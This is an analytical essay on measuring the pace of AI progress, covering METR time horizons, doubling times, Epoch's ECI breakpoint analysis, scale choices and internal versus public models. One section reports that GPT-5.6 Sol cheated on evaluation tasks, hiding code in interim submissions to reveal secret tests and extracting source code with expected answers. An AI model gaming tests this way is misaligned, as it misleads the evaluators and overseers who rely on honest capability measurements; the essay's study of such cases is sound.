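A two-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, as people often assume. AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The success rate is also an average, so a model's chance of completing a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower than half. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

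### One series, several doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved the tests to new software. The table gives METR's estimates at the time for the 50% horizons of some leading models, in minutes.

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
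| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The models had not changed, but the estimate for GPT-4 fell by 35% and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher later ones made the trend steeper, which shortened the doubling time. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The choice of starting date has an even larger effect.

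| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days | 3.4 |
| 2019 to late 2025 | 1.1, with original values for models before 2023 | 196 days | 3.6 |
| 2023 to late 2025 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 |
| 2023 to late 2025 | 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 |
| 2024 to late 2025 | Original | 109 days | 10 |
| 2024 to late 2025 | 1.1 | 89 days | 17 |

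Over two years, a horizon of one hour would grow to about 12 hours at the slowest of these rates and to almost 300 hours at the fastest. METR uses one working month, 167 hours, as a milestone. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. From there, the frontier would reach 167 hours in early 2027 if the horizon doubled every 89 days, and in spring 2028 if it doubled every 207 days.

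Wiblin's figure of four months is also common. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives four months as a possible doubling time for 2024 and seven months for the full series. News reports sometimes confuse the two. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) states that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The headline finding of Kwa and colleagues was seven months.

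A doubling time is therefore hard to interpret without the time window it covers. The long window averages over different eras of AI, while the short one depends on few models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on seven frontier models. Establishing whether the growth rate really changed in 2024 requires a statistical test, not just a comparison of windows.

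Doubling times also depend on how researchers time the tasks. On their own tasks, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models, but when they applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, they got about 70 days. The human times for SWE-bench Verified are guesses at how long engineers who already know the code would take, and they were especially low for the easiest tasks. The tasks that weak models pass are mostly easy ones, so these models' horizons came out too short and the later growth looked too fast.

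### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

An error that affects all tasks equally does much less damage. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be too, but the time between doublings would stay the same. In METR's January note, one of the original paper's main authors accordingly puts more trust in the long-run slope than in any single value. He writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

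ErnestScribbler's November 2026 re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this distinction. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's standard analysis treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task is long raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

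Errors that grow or shrink with task length would distort the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short. A related problem, raised in METR's January note, is that most of the long tasks have no measured human time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart, and their horizons of 60 and 320 minutes imply a doubling every 3.7 months. If METR had overestimated how long the long tasks take people, and the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 160 minutes, the doubling time would be 6.4 months and most of the apparent speed-up of 2025 would disappear.

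### The end of the task suite

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only 5 of them. Researchers estimated the times for the other 26. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. According to METR's March note, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length.

Errors of this size inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if METR overestimated its length. METR simulated the effect and put it at roughly 30% for frontier models, but could not rule out anything between 0 and 60%.

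On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalized steep curves and so made all the curves slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve crosses the 50% line near the longest tasks, and a flatter curve crosses it at an even longer task length. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had tended to lower the horizons of weak models, so it had also made the trend slightly too steep. METR calculated the 89-day doubling time before the correction.

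Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon when METR published the March note, so its value depended most on the choice of method:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has not published | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Standard method, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |

Opus 4.6's horizon drops when the published tasks are excluded, almost entirely because of a handful of research-engineering tasks on which it did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. A few tasks can therefore change a frontier model's horizon by 40% even when the scores are legitimate.

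In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. At that level, a model fails so few tasks that the data barely constrain the upper part of its curve. As of May, METR had also published no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

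### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

A different problem arose in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depends on how METR scores the runs in which it cheated. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the secret tests for its answer. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

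| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | not given |

The top and bottom values differ by a factor of 24, or 4.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, this difference is a year and a half of progress. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

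There is no clearly right way to score a run in which a model cheats. The model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success rewards the model for exploiting flaws in the test. Leaving such runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The amount of cheating also depends on the wording of the instructions, so a small change to a prompt could alter a model's measured horizon.

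METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge a single model, but if METR considers a value plausible because it fits the trend, that value cannot also be evidence that the trend continues.

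On 20 November 2026, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. Their title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

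### Does human time track difficulty for AI?

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, so each doubling of that time makes the task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

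For comparison, they used a version of METR's formula in which all AI models share the same slope, because it predicts unseen results better than separate slopes do. They then tried two more flexible alternatives. One replaces the straight line with a curve that can bend but never fall, and this curve is the same for every AI model. The other also gives each task its own difficulty:

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

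The difficulty $\theta_i$ of task $i$ is the typical difficulty $f$ of tasks that take humans time $T_i$, plus a shift $\xi$ shared across its family of similar tasks, plus a deviation $\varepsilon$ specific to the task. A one-hour task can therefore be easier or harder for AI than most one-hour tasks.

This second alternative also accounts for the similarity of repeated runs. If the runs were independent, a model would pass all or fail all of its attempts at a task in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure is 83%. Eight runs on one task therefore contain much less information than single runs on eight different tasks.

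Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. They compared the predictions on 12 measures, which combine four ways of scoring a prediction with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both alternatives scored better on average than the straight line on all 12. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

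The time a task takes humans predicted its difficulty for AI well across the whole range, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

If 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are about equally hard, an AI model with a 15-minute horizon can be only slightly more successful on either kind than a model with a 4-minute horizon, even though its horizon is almost two doublings longer. The re-analysis substantially changes the horizons of six models in this range, in some cases to values outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, whose horizons are well above 30 minutes, all the methods give nearly the same success curves.

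The re-analysis also produced an ability score for each AI model that does not involve minutes. After Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and visibly more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's straight line does not account for the flat region, so it appears to capture general ability on the suite better than it captures the human time at which success is 50%. If so, the chart is close to an ability index like the ECI, with an axis labelled in minutes.

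None of this contradicts the exponential growth, which Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge. The fits do not use release dates, so the formula does not create the trend. On validity, they recommend reading horizons alongside a plot of difficulty against human time, because the plot for a new set of longer tasks could have another flat stretch or a steep one. They also assume, without testing, that the tasks represent real work, that one number for difficulty and one for ability are enough, and that human time means the same thing across tasks.

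### Is an hour a better unit than an index point?

The strongest argument for measuring capability in hours is that people can interpret them without knowing anything about the test. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a common currency for very different kinds of tasks. It also takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

A time horizon also depends on whose working time is used to measure it. Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from METR's software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. AI performance was consistent with the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to only 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the project.

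Time horizons also vary with the type of work. In a January note, METR estimated that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 1 to 3 minutes in visual computer use. Even within software, the time a task takes does not always predict whether a model will succeed. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours required.

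METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated them for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources. The longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier ones. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and cites internal data from OpenAI and Google.

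To measure pace, it matters whether equal steps on the chart, such as those from 1 hour to 2 and from 8 to 16, represent equal increases in difficulty. METR's formula assumes that they do, because with a slope of 0.6 every doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by 0.55, whatever the starting length. Nguyen and Fithian's fitted curve is close to straight above 30 minutes, so the data roughly support this assumption. The support is weaker for the step from 8 to 16 hours, where most of the human times are estimates. If tasks listed at 16 hours really took 11, that step would be only half a doubling. Difficulty for AI is also a fitted scale, so it is open to the same objection that capability has no natural vertical axis.

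In practical terms, the steps are unequal, since the first adds one hour of work and the second adds eight. Neither doubles the amount of work that a company can hand over to AI, because METR expects the remaining failures to be more complex and to take more human effort to fix. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't measure horizons at success rates nearly that high.

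Hours are therefore the better unit for someone deciding which well-defined software tasks to give to an AI model. They are not clearly better for detecting acceleration, since METR's horizons and an ability score without units trace almost the same line. At very long durations, even the everyday meaning of an hour of work becomes uncertain. A person on a three-year project talks to colleagues and gets feedback from a manager, but METR's tasks include neither, so they cannot show whether a model with a three-year horizon could do the job alone or only with the same supervision.

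## When a change in the trend counts as an acceleration

A change in the trend counts as a meaningful acceleration only if it passes three tests, so a shorter doubling time in a recent window is not enough by itself. The change passes the noise test if it is larger than measurement error would easily produce and does not depend on one analyst's choice of models, dates or curve. It passes the scale test if it remains after a reasonable change of scale. It passes the decision test if it is large enough that someone should act differently because of it.

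The apparent acceleration of AI capabilities in 2024 is a good test case for these criteria, because several groups have analysed it and two years of later data now exist.

### The bend in April 2024

Epoch AI estimated ECI scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. The record scores over that period make up a frontier series of 17 points, to which Epoch fitted a line with one bend:

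$$y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\ t - t_0)$$

Here $y$ is the frontier score, $t$ is time and $t_0$ is the breakpoint, the date when the slope changes from $b$ to $b + c$. Epoch tried 5,000 breakpoints and kept the one that gave the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The frontier score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast. Epoch also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

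A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has two more adjustable parameters. Epoch therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, scores that penalise extra parameters and for which lower is better. The bend lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. These differences correspond to odds of about 13 to 1 and 6 to 1 in favour of the bend, which is good but not overwhelming evidence. When Epoch resampled the frontier points 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

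The size and date of the change are much less certain than its existence:

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

### Eight curves and four metrics

A speed-up can be described in ways other than a single bend, but Epoch AI's first analysis did not compare a single bend with a smooth curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight curves on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark.

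| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump and change slope |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line, or a line with one bend if BIC prefers it | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented | $a + t(b + c \ln t)$ | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by equal steps |
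| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Rises |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by equal percentages |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

Because the horizons are already logarithms, an exponential curve through them means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI prepared each metric's data in four ways, in case the result depended on that choice. One version kept only models that set a record on release. Another kept the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two had a value for every day, one by repeating the best score so far until a model beat it, and the other by drawing a straight line from each record to the next.

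Epoch then scored the curves on how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the errors of its predictions for the following six months. It then added one more observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the series. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, penalises a curve that follows noise, because such a curve predicts new data badly. Epoch had chosen in advance to use six months as the main horizon, but it also compared the curves at other horizons, from the next data point to 12 months. Finally, it checked whether a different curve came first when it left out single observations or blocks of 10% of the days.

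Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. The reasoning split, in which reasoning models start with a jump and then improve two to three times as fast as other models, described these three best. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

The reasoning split benefits from hindsight, since nobody in June 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before they existed. Several other upward-bending curves also did well on each metric, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate. Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* uses a different statistical method and similarly finds that four shapes of growth fit METR's data equally well but give different forecasts. The steady trend reaches a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, while a quadratic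 one reaches it between mid-2028 and early 2032. The data can therefore support the claim that progress sped up without showing whether it is still speeding up.

### How more frequent releases imitate faster progress

Epoch's fourth way of preparing the data, daily interpolation, addresses a problem with any series of public models. Suppose laboratories improve their best internal model by exactly 1 point a month for three years, starting from 100. In the first two years they release a model only each January, and in the third year they release one every month. The table shows averages of the monthly values.

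| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Gain in year 2 | Gain in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best internal model | 105.5 | 117.5 | 129.5 | 12 | 12 |
| Best public model | 100 | 112 | 129.5 | 12 | 17.5 |
| Public models, interpolated | 105.5 | 117.5 | 129.5 | 12 | 12 |

Measured by the best public model, progress speeds up by 46% in the third year, even though the laboratories work at the same pace throughout. The public frontier is up to 11 months out of date in the first two years, and the switch to monthly releases produces a one-time gain by closing that gap. In a fourth year of monthly releases, the gain would fall back to 12. Interpolation removes this apparent acceleration by drawing a straight line from each record to the next, which spreads the gain over the months in which the laboratories made it. It requires the next record, so it cannot correct the most recent months.

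Frequent releases also inflate a frontier series because the top score is partly luck, and interpolation does not correct this. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score among two equally capable models will be about 1 point too high on average, and among ten about 3 points too high. Going from two models to ten would therefore raise the top score by about 2 points without any gain in capability. That is too small to explain a change from 8 points a year to 15 that lasts for years, but it could distort a comparison between two quarters.

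### How soon a doubling would be visible

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method would detect a sudden doubling of the pace. They simulated models whose capability rose at a steady rate until a chosen date and twice as fast afterwards, then gave each model noisy scores on a random quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks. They estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, fitted a bent line to the frontier, and declared an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a threshold.

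With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling two to three months after it began. With eight times as much noise, detection took about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models accelerated. Surprisingly, the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a doubling.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Suppose a doubling begins in 10 out of 100 periods and the method catches every one. It would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90 periods, so fewer than one alarm in four would be right. In its summary for general readers, Epoch AI mentions the two to three months but not the false alarms, though it acknowledges that real accelerations may be more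 gradual than a single break. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which then need to be checked against other evidence. When they applied it to real data, they found a speed-up of 1.95 times in spring 2024, just below their threshold of 2.

Time horizons are even less suited to short periods. METR puts the usual error at about a factor of 2 in each direction, and more for recent models. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because their errors are correlated. Over three months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 1.7, and one that doubles every two months grows by a factor of 2.8. A factor-of-2 error could hide that difference. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* also notes that the chart has a visible trend over years but not over shorter periods. In METR's original estimates, the intervals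 for GPT-4 (2.5 to 9.7 minutes) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (9.5 to 34 minutes) overlap slightly, although the two models came out 15 months apart.

### A jump, a new slope or a lucky date

A fitted line can make a one-off jump look like a lasting change of slope. If the frontier gained 8 points a year throughout a two-year window and also jumped by 6 points in the middle, a straight line fitted to that window would rise by 12.5 points a year. A forecaster who extended the line would expect the extra 4.5 points every year, even though the jump happened only once.

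The date of the ECI break suggests that a jump played a part. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, after the end of the 90% interval for the break, so taken literally, progress sped up before the release of the models that are supposed to explain it. However, Epoch required the two segments of its fitted line to meet, so the line could not include a jump. If the frontier jumped in September and then rose more steeply, the best-fitting bend would fall earlier, where the steeper line, extended backwards, meets the old one. With Epoch's slopes, a jump of 3 points in September is enough to move the bend back to April.

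A jump cannot be the whole explanation, though. The frontier has advanced about 14 points a year since September 2024, entirely after the first reasoning models arrived, so the faster progress continued after any jump.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) accepts that reasoning models contributed to the faster pace but expects that pace to end. It models capability as the sum of two S-shaped curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. It places the steepest point of the base curve just after September 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in the near future. Progress would then level off unless there were another breakthrough of similar size. Frontier capability has kept rising since the forecast appeared in February 2026, which counts against an early plateau. But an S-curve is almost straight around its steepest point, so a few more months on trend cannot rule one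 out.

Another objection is that analysts chose the breakpoint after seeing the data. A search over 5,000 dates will often find a bend in pure noise, as the false alarms in the simulations show, and counting the date as one extra parameter probably does not penalise the search enough. The best reply is to check the old fit against new data. Epoch's first analysis ended in December 2025. From Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the frontier gained 9.4 points. The slope from before April 2024 predicts a gain of 4.6, and the later slope predicts 8.6. Both scores have intervals several points wide, so this one comparison is not conclusive, but the later slope came closer to the actual gain and was fitted before the June 2026 score existed.

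### Whether the metrics confirm one another

Agreement among the three metrics would be strong evidence only if their errors were independent, and they are not. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, all of which Ho and colleagues list among the benchmarks behind the ECI. METR's tasks mostly involve software. Computers can check answers automatically in both mathematics and software, which makes these fields natural targets for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results. If laboratories put much more effort into such tasks in 2024, all three metrics would have risen faster even if progress in other abilities had not sped up.

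Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular measure. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models in late 2025. A developer that trained on machine-learning and cybersecurity problems like these could gain one or two more successes and lengthen its model's horizon considerably.

Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of optimisation in the ECI data. They split recent benchmarks by whether any major laboratory had published a score on them, then estimated each model's capability separately from each group. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on their capability scale for the benchmarks that laboratories publish, which is about two and a half months of progress. Random splits often produced gaps as large, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the difference was not statistically significant.

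This is a reasonable answer to the charge that laboratories train for particular tests, but a weak one to the broader objection, because a benchmark that no laboratory reports can still consist of programming problems. WeirdML is one of the benchmarks that laboratories had not reported, and the index built from its second version is the only one of the four metrics without an acceleration. That fits the objection, but Epoch AI offers two other explanations. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break in the trend.

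Evidence from outside these metrics also suggests that progress has been uneven. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tasks, compared with an earlier expectation of 4 times. This is a difference in the length of the horizons, not in how fast they are growing, but it means that a trend on one kind of task is a poor guide to another.

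How much the objection matters depends on the claim. Models did begin to improve faster at programming and mathematics, whatever the laboratories' motives, so the 2024 change passes the noise test for these fields. Epoch itself warns that progress may not have sped up comparably on work that is hard to check.

### The same progress on another scale

No choice of scale for the ECI is uniquely correct, so a gradual acceleration on one scale can be steady progress on another. A sudden acceleration is more robust. If $g$ is a smooth change of scale with no flat spots, the rate of progress on the new scale is

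$$\frac{d}{dt}\,g(C(t)) = g'(C)\,C'(t)$$

The capability $C$ is the same just before and just after a sudden break, so $g'(C)$ is the same too. Changing the scale therefore multiplies both rates by the same number, and their ratio remains 1.85.

The 2024 change therefore passes the scale test if it was sudden, but the data do not establish that it was. The interval for the date of the break covers 17 months, and smooth curves fit nearly as well as broken ones. If the change was gradual, a fairly mild rescaling could remove it. For example, if an ECI point lost half its value every 25 points up the scale, the frontier's average pace would be about the same before and after April 2024. Over the 13 ECI points where ARC-AGI is useful, this rescaling would change the value of a point by about 30%, which noise could well hide. METR's series is not an independent check, because its horizons almost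 coincide with the ability scores in Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis, and those scores depend on the same kind of S-shaped formula as the ECI.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark from October 2026, shows an acceleration that clearly depends on the scale. It measured how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. Twenty models attempted eight open-ended AI research problems, with 40 hours on one H100 chip per attempt. A separate AI model wrote all the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the baseline.

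The same runs were scored in two ways. The compute multiplier compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same result, so a model scores 2 if it needs 20 hours to reach a result that takes the expert 40. The performance multiplier compares the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time.

| | Doubling time before December 2025 | Doubling time since |
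|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 14.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Performance multiplier | 14.6 months | 14.6 months (no significant break) |

A model's score and its compute multiplier can grow at different rates because research has diminishing returns. Suppose the expert reaches 95% of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the last 5%. A model that finishes at 95% has a compute multiplier of 0.5, and one that finishes at 100% has a multiplier of 1, so improving the score by about 5% doubles the multiplier. As models approach the expert's final score, small gains in score can therefore produce large savings in computing time.

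Both scales are valid, because a laboratory short of chips cares about computing time and a customer who receives only the final result cares about its quality. But the claim that AI's skill at designing experiments has accelerated is incomplete unless the scale is stated, since the same runs support it on one scale but not the other.

### How large a change has to be to matter

The choice of scale can have large practical consequences. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend in compute multipliers into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that results on one chip carry over to research at full scale.

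Some companies' safety frameworks specify how much acceleration would matter to them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the thresholds in these frameworks. Anthropic's requires that progress be twice as fast as it would be without significant AI contributions to research, and that it be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause. The comparison also includes a threshold of progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

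Whether an acceleration passes the decision test depends on the decision. The 2024 acceleration would not have counted by Anthropic's standard, because the best estimate is slightly below a doubling, although the interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the likely cause was a new type of model, not AI systems doing research. But it matters a great deal to someone planning a retraining programme, because a gain the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, about 24 ECI points, takes 2.9 years at the old rate and under 1.6 years at the new one.

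Higher thresholds are easier to check. At the usual 14 points a year, the frontier gains 3.5 points in three months. Doubling the pace would add another 3.5, which is about the size of the error in one leading model's score. A fivefold pace would add 14, which is too large to be mistaken for ordinary error. But the frontier would have advanced a long way before anyone confirmed a fivefold acceleration.

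Any such threshold also needs a baseline from a fixed period. If the pace rises by 20% every year and the company always compares it with the previous year, the ratio stays at 1.2 and never reaches 2, even though progress after five years is 2.5 times as fast as at the start. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore recommends a fixed time frame for the trend.

### Three months in spring 2026

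In May 2026, people in the industry wanted to know whether the previous three months were the start of a new acceleration. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and followed it two months later with Mythos, a model with striking hacking abilities. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compared several indicators and concluded it was too early to tell.

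Whether the benchmarks showed an acceleration depended on what Mythos was compared with. On AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos appeared to represent six months of progress in two. Outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch's scale, roughly on the industry trend. The outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's figures, so the two results were not independent. Mythos was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but not of the industry trend, as one would expect if Anthropic had been behind and was catching up.

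The other indicators were no more decisive:

- The combined revenue of the leading companies was growing faster, from 4.7-fold in 2025 to an annualised eightfold in 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total would speed up as Anthropic's share rose even if neither company did.
- Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive. Todd preferred an outside estimate of 1.6 times, which he thought would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times, too little to explain Mythos.
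- The price of renting computing power had risen by 30% in four months, after falling by about 30% a year. That could mean that AI work had become more valuable, or it could be a temporary shortage.

Todd considered luck and an unusually large training run the most plausible explanations for Mythos. He also stated what would change his mind, so readers can check his analysis against later data. From AECI, he predicted that Mythos would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about 6 hours. METR could not confirm the 50% figure because measurements from its tasks are unreliable above 16 hours. Todd also asked whether the next one or two major models would be above the ECI trend too. GPT-5 is a convenient starting point for that comparison because every edition of the index fixes its score at 150.

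| Model | ECI | Expected at 14 points a year from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 161.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 167 | 165 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 173.4 | about 168 |

The June and September models were above the trend by less than the likely error in their scores, so Todd's caution was justified for the summer. Claude Fable 5.2 is about 5 points above the trend, or more than four months ahead. Some of that lead may come from revisions to the index, and a single high score is the kind of evidence Todd was right to distrust in May. In the public series, the evidence for a new acceleration therefore still comes mainly from one model. But METR's best estimate from Anthropic's internal data is that the company's pace roughly doubled between October 2025 and October 2026. If that is right, the three months Todd examined fell within a real acceleration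 at one laboratory, which was not visible in the public index at the time.

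## Measuring pace inside a laboratory

Laboratory staff can work with a new model for weeks or months before anyone outside hears of it, and the laboratory may never release it. Public indexes and horizons therefore record a change in pace late, and sometimes not at all.

### What a growing delay hides

A constant delay does little harm. If every model reaches the public three months after the staff get it, the public series runs three months late but has the right slope. A growing delay makes progress look slower than it is. If $L$ is the delay, then

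$$\text{public rate} = \text{internal rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{dL}{dt}\right)$$

Suppose a laboratory doubles its pace and, over the following year, its release delay grows from one month to seven. In those 12 months the public sees only six months of internal progress. At double speed, that equals a year of progress at the old speed, so the public record shows no acceleration.

Anthropic had several unreleased models in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Outsiders can only guess why the company held them back. Mowshowitz suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 might be specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors.

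Unreleased models can affect an estimate of pace even if they are only slightly ahead of public ones. In a forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and differ from them by less than 2 index points, or about three weeks of progress. But a trend that began only a year ago has few data points, so each additional model matters. According to Mowshowitz, an Anthropic system card (a technical report published with a new model) estimated the company's current pace at about 1.7 times the earlier rate, and adding the latest internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9 times.

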